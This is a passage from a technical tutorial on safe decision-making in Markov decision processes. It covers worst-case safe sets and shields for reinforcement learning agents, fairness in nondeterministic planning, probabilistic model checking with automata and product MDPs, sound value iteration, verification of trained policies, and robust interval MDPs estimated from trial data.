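A replanner gets stuck in dead ends because its model lets it plan as if the bad outcomes won't happen. The opposite approach is to assume that an opponent always picks the worst possible outcome of every action. A guarantee that holds against this opponent holds whichever outcomes occur. The designer then needs to know only which outcomes each action can have (its support), not their probabilities.

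Treating every possible outcome as an opponent's choice is attractive when nobody has reliable probabilities. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, point out that probabilities may be unavailable, hard to estimate or liable to change, for example when a robot meets an unexpected obstacle. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* notes that even when a small risk is acceptable, simplifications in the model can make it hard to choose the right threshold. Sometimes the opponent is real, as in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, where Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) consider an attacker who feeds false data of limited size into a control signal. Such an attacker picks the worst moment, so past frequencies don't reliably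 predict what will happen.

### Computing the largest safe set

The aim is to find every state from which the agent can avoid bad states for ever, whatever the opponent does.

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not bad.
2. Delete from W every state in which each action has at least one possible successor outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

The repetition matters because deleting one state can remove another state's last safe action. Suppose a car is heading towards a cliff. Step 2 first deletes the states where the car is at the edge and moving too fast to stop, then the states that lead unavoidably to those, and so on until it reaches states where braking still works.

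If the number of states is finite, the algorithm stops within that many rounds. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, cites a classical result that the whole computation can run in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

The final W is the largest safe set. If a strategy avoids bad states whatever the outcomes, then each state it might visit has an action whose successors are all states it might visit. None of these states can be the first of them that step 2 deletes, so they all stay in W.

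In the ledge example, Pit is the only bad state, so W starts as {Start, Goal}. Goal stays in W because the agent never leaves it. Start also stays in W because, although the ledge may lead to Pit, the detour leads only to Goal. Neither state is removed, so the algorithm stops, and the detour is the only action at Start that is sure to keep the agent in W. The algorithm never uses the probability of a fall, so it would rule out the ledge even if that probability were one in a billion instead of 0.05.

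### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used this set to build a shield, a filter between a learning agent and its environment. The shield allows only actions whose possible successors all lie in W. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, which also works for an agent that has finished training.

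To build the shield, the designer supplies two automata. One tracks the safety requirement, and the other, called the abstraction, describes what the environment might do. The abstraction can be much coarser than the MDP as long as it includes everything that can happen there. Together, the automata define a game in which each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton. The environment chooses the next observation, and the agent chooses the action.

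Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litres flow out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting game has 602 states. Its shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. The agent can still learn when heating the water uses the least energy, which the designer doesn't know.

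The shield has two guarantees, which Alshiekh and colleagues call correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the agent never violates the requirement and always has at least one action available. Every action that the shield allows in W leads to a state in W, and every state in W has at least one such action. An agent that starts in W therefore stays there forever, and W contains no bad states. This means the shield only has to look one step ahead, and it works for any policy.

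Minimal interference means that the shield never blocks a policy that carries no risk. Suppose it blocks an action because a possible successor s' is outside W. If s' is not itself bad, the algorithm deleted it because every action in s' may lead to a bad state or to a state deleted earlier. So whatever the agent does next, some finite chain of possible outcomes ends in a bad state. Each outcome in the chain has positive probability, so a policy with zero risk of failure never takes the blocked action.

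*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates both guarantees for a safety threshold of ν = 0 and shows that they can conflict at higher thresholds.

Both guarantees depend on the abstraction. If the tank springs a leak that the abstraction leaves out, they no longer hold. The shield may also block safe actions if the abstraction includes outcomes that never occur. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that their shield is the least restrictive one that works in every MDP consistent with the abstraction.

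### Reaching a goal by retrying

An opponent is harder to deal with when the agent has to reach a goal as well as avoid bad states. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan. A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one possible run, which is all that a replanner using all-outcomes determinization requires. A strong plan reaches it in every possible run. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but it never enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

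Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues point out in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) that a strong plan never visits the same state twice. If it did, the opponent could keep the agent in the same loop forever. A strong plan therefore takes fewer steps than there are states. This rules out many sensible strategies, such as trying to pick up an object until the attempt succeeds, which is an example of strong cyclic planning in *The Planning Spectrum* (2011).

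In the ledge example, taking the detour is a strong plan. Crossing the ledge is only a weak plan, since a fall into Pit is final. If a slip instead returns the agent to Start, repeatedly trying the ledge becomes a strong cyclic plan, but still not a strong one.

A strong cyclic plan succeeds almost surely in any finite MDP with the same support, for the same reason that a replanner does when it faces no dead ends. Every state the plan can reach has a path to the goal, so the agent can keep trying, and each attempt has at least a fixed positive chance of success. The designer doesn't need to know this minimum chance, which depends on p_min, because any positive value is enough. Conversely, a plan that isn't strong cyclic has a positive probability of entering a state from which it never reaches the goal.

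As with replanning, success may take a very long time.

The argument also depends on the probabilities staying fixed, or at least above some positive minimum. Suppose a latch has a 1 in 4 chance of opening at the first attempt and the chance halves with each failure. The latch could still open at any attempt, but the agent has about a 58% chance of never opening it.

Aminof and colleagues note that for other LTL formulas too, almost-sure satisfaction depends only on the supports if the MDP is finite and the policy has finite memory. Palasamudram and colleagues add that fast graph algorithms can find the states from which some policy succeeds almost surely.

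### Fairness and where its definitions disagree

Strong cyclic plans rely on the fairness assumption that planners add to FOND models. The usual version, state-action fairness, requires that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. In Rodriguez and colleagues' restatement of the definitions, a strong plan reaches the goal on every run, and a strong cyclic plan reaches it on every fair run.

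They also built a planner that lets the designer make different assumptions about different actions. A delivery robot's gripper might slip at random, which is fair, while a person might block the robot's way every time. Fairness can also be conditional. An agent that keeps removing blocks from a pile will eventually clear it, provided it doesn't also keep putting blocks back.

Aminof and colleagues compare state-action fairness with stochastic fairness, which assumes that outcomes are random with fixed but possibly unknown probabilities. Under stochastic fairness, a plan has to succeed with probability 1. The two assumptions are equivalent for any policy with finite memory when the goal is to eventually reach some state, but they can give different answers for other temporal goals.

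Their counterexample has three states in a row, L, M and R, and a single action. From L or R the action leads to M, and from M it leads to either L or R. The agent starts in L, and its goal is to be in L at some moment and in L again exactly two steps later, or F (L ∧ X X L) in LTL. If outcomes are random, every visit to L gives the agent another chance of returning straight away, so it achieves the goal almost surely. Now consider the run

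L M R M L M R M …

which repeats for ever. From M the agent goes to L infinitely often and to R infinitely often, so the run satisfies state-action fairness. But it always visits R between visits to L, so it never achieves the goal. State-action fairness ensures only that each single step recurs, whereas under stochastic fairness every finite sequence of steps that keeps being possible eventually occurs with probability 1.

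Three published planning algorithms, from 2013, 2018 and 2019, do not account for this difference. Each combines the model with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal, then looks for a plan that achieves the goal in every state-action fair run of the combined model. The automaton may treat "M just after L" and "M just after R" as different states. In the run above, the agent always goes to R from "M just after L", so the run is fair in the original model but unfair in the combined one. The algorithms therefore wrongly ignore this run and can accept plans that fail. Aminof and colleagues give a corrected algorithm for state-action fairness. They also show that the original construction is correct under stochastic fairness, so the older algorithms give the right answer when outcomes really are random.

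### How much a worst-case shield blocks

Refusing every action with any risk may leave the agent with few actions to choose from. Heck and colleagues tested the classical shield in four environments with three agents. The corridor is a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. In the power-management task, a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In the small and large drone tasks, a drone making deliveries has to cross a zone where it may crash into other drones. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and the random one picked any available action.

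The table gives each agent's probability of reaching a bad state without a shield, followed by the share of its choices that the classical shield allowed.

| Environment | Greedy agent | Timid agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% / 2.0% | 12.5% / 2.0% | 73.3% / 11.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% / 77.1% | 6.3% / 98.1% | 13.1% / 79.8% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% / 20.7% | 1.4% / 55.4% | 96.2% / 72.2% |
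| Large drone task | 91.2% / 16.0% | 1.6% / 98.7% | about 100% / 76.2% |

The shield reduced the risk to zero in every case, but the share of choices it blocked varied widely. In the corridor, it blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices to remove a risk of 12.5%. The share blocked is also a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. In the small drone task, the shield blocked 45% of the timid agent's choices, although that agent's risk was only 1.4%. It blocked only 28% of the random agent's choices, although that agent nearly always crashed without the shield.

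A policy with zero risk existed in all four environments. If no such policy exists, the algorithm deletes the initial state and the shield can't guarantee anything.

### Unbounded noise and the assumption of a bound

Gaussian noise can make the safe set empty. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that this noise is unbounded. Every action may therefore lead to a bad region, and the algorithm deletes every state in the first round.

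Suppose a robot must stay within five standard deviations of a central point and returns to the centre before each disturbance. Its chance of leaving the region is about 6 in 10 million at each step, but about 44% over a million steps, and over an infinite run it will almost surely leave. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore treats the probability of leaving within a finite time as a more promising target.

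The usual way to make the worst-case approach workable is to assume that disturbances come from a bounded set D. Engineers then look for a robust control invariant set, which is a set of states from each of which the controller has an action that keeps the system in the set for every disturbance in D. Trodden and colleagues describe the same deletion procedure for this case, starting from the set of states that satisfy the constraints.

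*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives a strong reason to compute such sets. It considers systems with a fixed controller and continuous dynamics, where both the safe region and D are closed and bounded and disturbances can occur arbitrarily close to any point of D. It proves that the region contains an invariant set if and only if some starting state has a positive probability of staying in the region forever. So if no state in the region is safe in the worst case, the system will almost surely leave the region, wherever it starts. But a state outside the invariant set may still be fairly safe. In the ledge example, an agent that always takes the ledge has a 95% chance of reaching Goal and staying there, although Start is not in any invariant set for that policy.

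A larger D makes the invariant set smaller. Suppose a balancing robot's lean doubles at each step, its motor can correct the lean by up to 6 degrees, and a gust then changes it by up to b degrees in either direction. The robot falls if the lean exceeds 10 degrees. If c is the largest lean in a safe set, the worst gust must not push the robot beyond c, so 2c − 6 + b ≤ c, or c ≤ 6 − b. A gust can also push an upright robot to b degrees, so c must be at least b. The largest safe lean is therefore 6 degrees with no gusts, 4 degrees with b = 2, and 3 degrees with b = 3. If b exceeds 3, no safe set exists. The deletion procedure may also never finish when states are continuous. With no gusts, it cuts the largest allowed lean from 10 degrees to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and keeps approaching 6 without reaching it.

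Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for a disturbance size beyond which no controller can keep a linear system within its limits. For unstable systems like this robot, the critical size depends mainly on how fast deviations grow. Engineers can use such results to decide how strong a motor has to be.

Caution also has drawbacks when a safe set exists. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a robustness margin makes the certified set smaller and the filter more restrictive. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that known bounds are uncommon in practice and lead to overly conservative behaviour. It also argues that standard methods of estimating a robot's position produce errors that may be unbounded.

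If the noise is unbounded, choosing a bound means accepting some probability that the noise will exceed it. Suppose the gusts that hit the balancing robot are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The largest bound that leaves a safe set is 3 degrees. Each gust has a 0.27% chance of exceeding it, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 gusts will is about 93%. The robot may survive that gust, but the guarantee no longer covers it. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, the chance over 1,000 gusts drops to about 0.06%. The worst-case calculation gives the same safe set in both cases, so the designer needs the probabilities to tell how likely the guarantee is to hold.

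## Computing the probability that a specification is met

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a model satisfies a specification. A designer can use it to calculate how risky the ledge is under any policy, which neither a worst-case shield nor a replanner does, and compare the result with the safety threshold ν. The designer can then accept a small risk where it saves a lot of time or money. The method assumes a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, so it does not account for errors in estimating them.

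### The lowest possible risk

Let p(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. If s is bad, p(s) = 1. Otherwise the agent takes some action a, which leads to s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The lowest risk from there is p(s'), because the future of an MDP depends only on the current state. Averaging over the outcomes gives the lowest risk after action a, and the agent should pick the action with the smallest average:

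p(s) = minₐ Σ P(s' | s, a) p(s').

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest probability of reaching a goal.

The equations can have several solutions. In the ledge example, Goal leads only to itself, so its equation is p(Goal) = p(Goal), which holds for any number. The correct solution is the smallest, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes for the maximum version, so p(Goal) = 0. The states with a lowest risk of 0 are exactly the largest safe set W that a worst-case shield uses. A program can therefore find them first, without using the probabilities, and fix their risk at 0. The equations for the remaining states then have only one solution.

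At Start, the ledge has a risk of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the detour has a risk of 0, so p(Start) = 0. Suppose a robot has to make the trip three times. If it takes the ledge every time, its risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143. A limit of ν = 0.1 allows at most two crossings, which have a risk of 0.0975, so the robot can take the ledge twice and the detour once. If it doesn't fall, the total cost is 7, compared with 15 for the three detours that a worst-case shield would require.

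The robot needs to know how many trips it has made, so the state must include that number. Solving the Bellman equation for p also isn't enough to find this policy, since the solution always takes the detour. Finding the lowest-cost policy within a risk limit is a constrained problem, and the best policy may choose some actions at random. Here, the robot could also take the ledge on its third trip with probability up to about 0.055 without its total risk exceeding 0.1.

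### Thresholds inside a formula

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for stating limits on probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) uses it to check trained agents. The formula P≤0.1(F pit) means that the probability of ever reaching the pit is at most 0.1. Such a formula is either true or false in each state, so it can appear inside another formula. For example, P≥0.9(F P≤0.01(F pit)) means that with probability at least 0.9, the agent reaches a state from which the probability of ever reaching the pit is at most 0.01.

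In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own P. Probabilistic LTL instead puts one threshold on a whole LTL formula. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of an agent that should fetch coffee, take it to the office and avoid a decoration:

P≥0.9(F(coffee ∧ F office)) ∧ P≥0.9(G ¬decoration).

If a specification requires each of two parts to hold in at least 90% of runs, it guarantees only that both hold together in at least 80% of runs, because the parts may fail in different runs. A designer who wants both to hold together in at least 90% of runs can put them inside a single probability operator, P.

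### Building the product MDP

The Bellman equation deals with reaching a state, but the specification "fetch coffee, then go to the office" also depends on the order of events. Arriving at the office counts as success only if the agent already has the coffee. The standard solution is to track progress with an automaton that runs alongside the MDP, and to add the automaton's state to the agent's state, which produces the product MDP.

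Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then reach a door on the far side of the ledge, which is written F(key ∧ F door) in LTL. From Hall, the action "fetch" leads to the key room, and "ledge" leads to Door with probability 0.95 and to Pit with probability 0.05. The action "back" safely returns the agent to Hall from the key room or Door.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton. This one has the states "no key", "key" and "done". It moves to "key" when the agent enters the key room, and from "key" to "done" when the agent reaches the door.
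2. Pair the two initial states to get (Hall, no key).
3. For each action and each possible next state s', update the automaton using the labels of s'. The new pair keeps the probability of the original transition.
4. Repeat step 3 for each new pair until there are no more.

If δ is the automaton's transition function and L(s') is the set of labels of s', step 3 gives

P×((s', q') | (s, q), a) = P(s' | s, a) if q' = δ(q, L(s')), and 0 otherwise.

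The table lists the transitions that matter here. Nothing further can happen in Pit, and the formula is already true at "done".

| Product state | Action | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| (Hall, no key) | Fetch | (Key room, key) |
| (Hall, no key) | Ledge | (Door, no key) with 0.95, (Pit, no key) with 0.05 |
| (Door, no key) | Back | (Hall, no key) |
| (Key room, key) | Back | (Hall, key) |
| (Hall, key) | Fetch | (Key room, key) |
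| (Hall, key) | Ledge | (Door, done) with 0.95, (Pit, key) with 0.05 |

The Bellman equation can now be used to compute the highest probability of reaching "done". From (Hall, key), it is 0.95. Crossing without the key adds a risk and achieves nothing, so the best policy fetches the key first and succeeds with probability 0.95. Its action in Hall depends on the automaton's state. The policy is therefore memoryless in the product, but in the original MDP it needs memory to track whether the agent has the key.

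The product of an MDP with N states and an automaton with m states can have up to N × m states. In *MoChiBA*, Sickert and Křetínský describe the product's size as the limiting factor in checking MDPs against LTL formulas, so small automata are valuable.

### Automata that guess the future

Some formulas concern what happens infinitely often, such as G F dock, "the agent keeps returning to the dock". Checking them requires an automaton that reads infinite sequences, such as a Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula, so the usual translation produces nondeterministic ones, which may have several next states for the same label. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence if at least one series of choices passes through accepting states infinitely often.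 The right choice can depend on later labels, but this causes no trouble when the whole run is known, because a program can look ahead.

In an MDP, the policy has to make these choices before it observes the outcomes. Suppose a fair coin will show either a or b at the next step. The formula "next a or next b" (X a ∨ X b) is then certain to hold. But suppose the automaton must first move to one of two states, one that accepts only if a comes next and one that accepts only if b does. The coin matches the policy's choice half the time, so the product gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1. An automaton that stays in a single state until the toss gives the correct probability.

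*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. Its automaton accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but has to guess each symbol in advance. When fair coin flips generate the symbols, the product gives a probability of 0, although the true value is 1.

The error is always an underestimate of the probability that the formula is satisfied, because every accepting run in the product corresponds to a run that satisfies the formula. An underestimate is cautious if the formula describes what the agent should do, but it makes the agent look safer than it is if the formula describes a failure.

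The oldest solution is to use a deterministic automaton with a more complicated acceptance condition. A deterministic Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets (Gᵢ, Bᵢ). It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. The current state and input always determine the next state, so the product is always correct. However, the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

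A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton allows guesses only until it enters a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting states. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues build one with two deterministic parts and a single jump between them in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. The jump is a guess about which "always" conditions in the formula hold from now on, and the second part checks the guess. For "eventually stay at the dock for ever" (F G dock), the automaton waits in the first part, jumps, and then fails if the agent ever leaves the dock. In the product, jumping is an extra action that changes only the automaton's state. The policy can safely delay the jump until the agent reaches a set of states it will never leave, where every "always" condition is already settled with probability 1.

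These automata are also doubly exponential in size in the worst case, but they can be much smaller than Rabin automata. For a formula combining three fairness constraints, Sickert and colleagues' tool produced an automaton with 9 states, while the best Rabin translator produced one with 198. Across 359 formulas, mostly from earlier work, the difference was small, with totals of 9,518 and 10,616 states. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) later derived asymptotically size-optimal translations into Rabin, limit-deterministic and nondeterministic Büchi automata from a single theorem.

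Not every limit-deterministic automaton gives correct probabilities. *Determinization and Limit-determinization of Emerson-Lei automata* (2021) describes a construction that commits to a choice too early, and an example where it gives a probability of at most 1/2 when the true value is 1. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if its product with every finite MDP gives the true highest probability of satisfying the formula. Deterministic automata have this property, as do suitable limit-deterministic ones. Hahn and colleagues also introduced "slim" automata, which have at most two next states for the same label, so a learning agent does not have to try a very large number of possible jumps.

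*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an exponential-time algorithm for checking whether a given automaton is good for MDPs. It also proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

### End components

No finite prefix of a run can guarantee a formula such as G F dock, so the agent should try to reach an end component of the product. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An agent in an end component can stay there forever and visit every state in it infinitely often with probability 1. Conversely, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often almost surely form an end component.

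In a product with a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. Once inside one, the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Sickert and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps: build the product, find its largest end components, determine which are accepting, and compute the probability of reaching them. Only the last step depends on the probability values, since the others use only which transitions have nonzero probability.

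Suppose the dock is beyond the ledge and the agent can stay at the dock once it arrives. The dock is then an end component, and the agent satisfies G F dock with probability 0.95. Now suppose the agent must also keep returning to a warehouse on the near side, and the ledge is the only way to the dock. No end component contains both places, because each crossing may lead to Pit. The probability of success is 0, because the agent survives n crossings with probability 0.95ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

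### When to stop calculating

Programs often solve the Bellman equation by value iteration. To compute the probability of reaching a bad state, the program starts with a value of 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the equation to every state. The values rise towards the true probabilities but may never reach them exactly, so the program has to stop at some point.

Value iteration can give a badly wrong answer if it stops when the values hardly change. Suppose a machine has a 0.1% chance of breaking down and a 0.1% chance of finishing its job in each minute. Either is equally likely to happen first, so the probability that it breaks down before finishing is 0.5. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one update and 0.001998 after two. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would therefore report a probability of about 0.002.

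According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no sound stopping rule was known until a few years earlier, and all model checkers relied on best-effort rules without guarantees. The solution is to compute an upper bound as well. It starts at 0 for states known to be safe and at 1 for all others, and repeated updates with the same equation lower it. The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the program can stop when they are close enough. For the machine, the gap after n updates is 0.998ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after about 2,300 updates.

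End components can prevent the bounds from meeting. Palasamudram and colleagues give an example where the agent may enter an end component of two states, neither of which is the goal. Each state's upper bound depends on the other's, so both stay at 1, while the lower bounds stay at 0. This leaves the bounds for the initial state stuck at 0.5 and 1. Merging each maximal end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it solves the problem. For the lowest risk of reaching a bad state, fixing the risk at 0 throughout the safe set W has the same effect.

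Better bounds can also save a great deal of computation. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) uses the probability x of having reached the target within k steps and the probability y that the outcome is still open. After one minute, x = 0.001 and y = 0.998. If the outcome is still open, the situation is the same as at the start, so the risk r satisfies r = x + yr. This gives r = x/(1 − y) = 0.001/0.002 = 0.5 after a single step. In larger models the open states differ, and the method uses the smallest and largest values of x/(1 − y) among them as bounds.

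Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic could still invalidate a bound. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this with an implementation of the two-bound method that is formally proved correct.

### Checking a trained policy

PRISM and Storm are widely used probabilistic model checkers. They can find the best policy for a model or check a trained policy. Checking is simpler in one respect, because fixing the policy turns the model into a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no actions to choose. Roy and colleagues use PRISM on such chains to find formulas that distinguish good policies from bad ones.

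Gross and Spieker use Storm to check neural-network policies. Their program builds a Markov chain, starting from the initial state. At each state, it queries the network for the probability π(a | s) of each action and adds every state that these actions can lead to. The chain moves from s to s' with probability Σ π(a | s) P(s' | s, a), summed over the actions. For example, suppose the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2. If no other action leads to B, the chain moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The program doesn't analyse the network's weights, so the number of layers doesn't matter. However, the policy must be memoryless, and the states and actions must be discrete.

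Gross and Spieker trained agents with PPO on three tasks. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and Crazy Climber, in which a climber dodges falling objects, are simplified versions of Atari games. In Avoidance, the agent must stay away from two moving obstacles on a grid. They compared the full policy with an earlier method that follows only the policy's most likely action in each state. They also checked the whole MDP, which gives the highest probability that any policy could produce.

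| Task and event | Most likely action only | Full policy | Highest for any policy | States in full policy's chain | Time for full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 496 | 11 seconds |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40,960 | 22 minutes |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 15,625 | 22 minutes |

The Freeway agent reaches the other side 70% of the time, although a policy that always succeeds exists. In Crazy Climber, following only the most likely actions makes a policy that is certain to collide look perfectly safe. Keeping only the most likely outcome of an action is the same mistake, applied to the environment instead of the policy. The formula has no time limit, so even tiny risks at each step accumulate, and a collision probability of 1.0 doesn't mean that the agent collides quickly. A formula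 with a time limit, such as the 100 steps in Avoidance, is more informative.

Building the chains for these modest-sized models took 22 minutes, nearly all of the total time. Very large or continuous models need other methods.

### Rewards from temporal logic

An agent can also use the product MDP to learn a policy when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. After each step, it observes the new state and updates the automaton, so it knows its position in the product without building the product in advance. The designer attaches rewards to the automaton's states or transitions.

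The probability that a specification is met is simplest to compute for tasks that end after finitely many steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts at the end and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such rewards for several agents that learn at the same time, each with its own formula.

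Infinite runs have no final step at which to give the reward. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses a Rabin automaton and gives a positive reward for visiting Gᵢ and a penalty for visiting Bᵢ. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the method finds one, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The guarantee does not cover cases where the best achievable probability is lower. The method also requires a separate run of the learning algorithm for each pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ).

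*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. For finite MDPs, it proves that maximizing its reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula, even when that probability is below 1. Its algorithm also estimates this probability during training.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduces the problem to reaching a target. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, there is a small probability 1 − ζ that the run ends and the agent gets a reward of 1. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions earns the reward almost surely, while a run with only n of them earns it with probability 1 − ζⁿ, which is close to 0 when ζ is close to 1. With ζ = 0.999, a run with five accepting transitions earns the reward only 0.5%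 of the time.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount rewards, which changes the objective. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a run that first reaches the target at step k earns γᵏ instead of 1, where γ is the discount factor. The agent may therefore give up some probability of success to arrive sooner. Suppose the ledge takes one step and the detour takes seven. With γ = 0.99, the ledge is worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.941, and the detour is worth 0.99⁷, or about 0.932. The agent learns to take the ledge, although the detour is certain to succeed. With γ = 0.999, it would take the detour unless the detour were longer than 52 steps.

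*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines a special discount function on the product MDP and proves that maximizing the resulting reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. It describes similar guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem. For ordinary discounting, Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no general translation of the goal of reaching a target into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal policies. Every finite MDP has some γ close enough to 1 to give the right policy, but how close γ must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know when it starts learning.

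## Guarding against errors in the estimated probabilities

A model checker needs a probability for every transition, and in most applications someone has to estimate these from data. If the true probability of falling from the ledge is 0.12 rather than the estimated 0.05, a policy that seemed well within a limit of ν = 0.1 exceeds it. Researchers working on robust methods therefore want guarantees that hold for every distribution consistent with the data, not only for the best estimate.

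Optimization makes estimation errors worse. If an agent makes twenty attempts at a ledge with a true fall probability of 0.12, there is a 56% chance that it falls at most twice and estimates the risk at 0.1 or lower. With ten such ledges, at least one will almost certainly have an estimate that low. If 0.1 is the highest acceptable risk, a program searching for the best acceptable route will choose that ledge.

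### Robust and interval MDPs

A robust MDP assigns each state s and action a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over next states, instead of a single distribution. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a game. The agent picks an action, an adversary called "nature" picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. In an interval MDP, the set contains every distribution in which each transition probability lies between its lower and upper bounds.

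Let p(s) now be the lowest risk of reaching a bad state that the agent can guarantee against this adversary. It is 1 in bad states, and elsewhere

p(s) = minₐ max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ μ(s') p(s').

The right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator. If each set contains one distribution, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation. If each set contains every distribution over the action's possible outcomes, the adversary can make the worst outcome certain, like the opponent a classical shield guards against. Most robust models lie between these extremes.

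When each probability is given as an interval, the adversary's best choice is easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to Goal with probability 0.6 to 0.8, to a narrow step with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and to Pit with probability 0.05 to 0.15. The lowest risk from the step is 0.2.

1. Give every outcome its lower bound. These add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to hand out.
2. Raise the riskiest outcome, Pit, to its upper bound of 0.15. This uses 0.10.
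3. Give the remaining 0.15 to the next riskiest outcome, the step. It rises to 0.25, short of its upper bound, and Goal stays at 0.6.

The worst-case risk is 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20. Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every action at each update.

### From trials to an interval

The bounds usually come from repeated trials. If an agent falls k times in n attempts at the ledge, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the true fall probability is within

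√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed rate k/n. Suppose 200 trials produce 10 falls. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.096, so the upper bound is 0.146 and the ledge fails a limit of 0.1. If 2,000 trials produce 100 falls, the estimate is still 0.05, but the margin shrinks to 0.030. The upper bound is then 0.080 and the ledge passes. Halving the margin always takes four times as many trials.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded random quantity, which makes it loose for yes-or-no outcomes. The Clopper-Pearson interval is specific to such outcomes. For 10 falls in 200 trials, its upper bound is about 0.090, the fall probability at which 10 or fewer falls would have only a 2.5% chance. The ledge therefore already passes after 200 trials. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared several such formulas and found that Clopper-Pearson does best when the true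 probability is close to 0 or 1. Failure probabilities in a reasonably safe system are usually close to 0.

### Dividing the confidence

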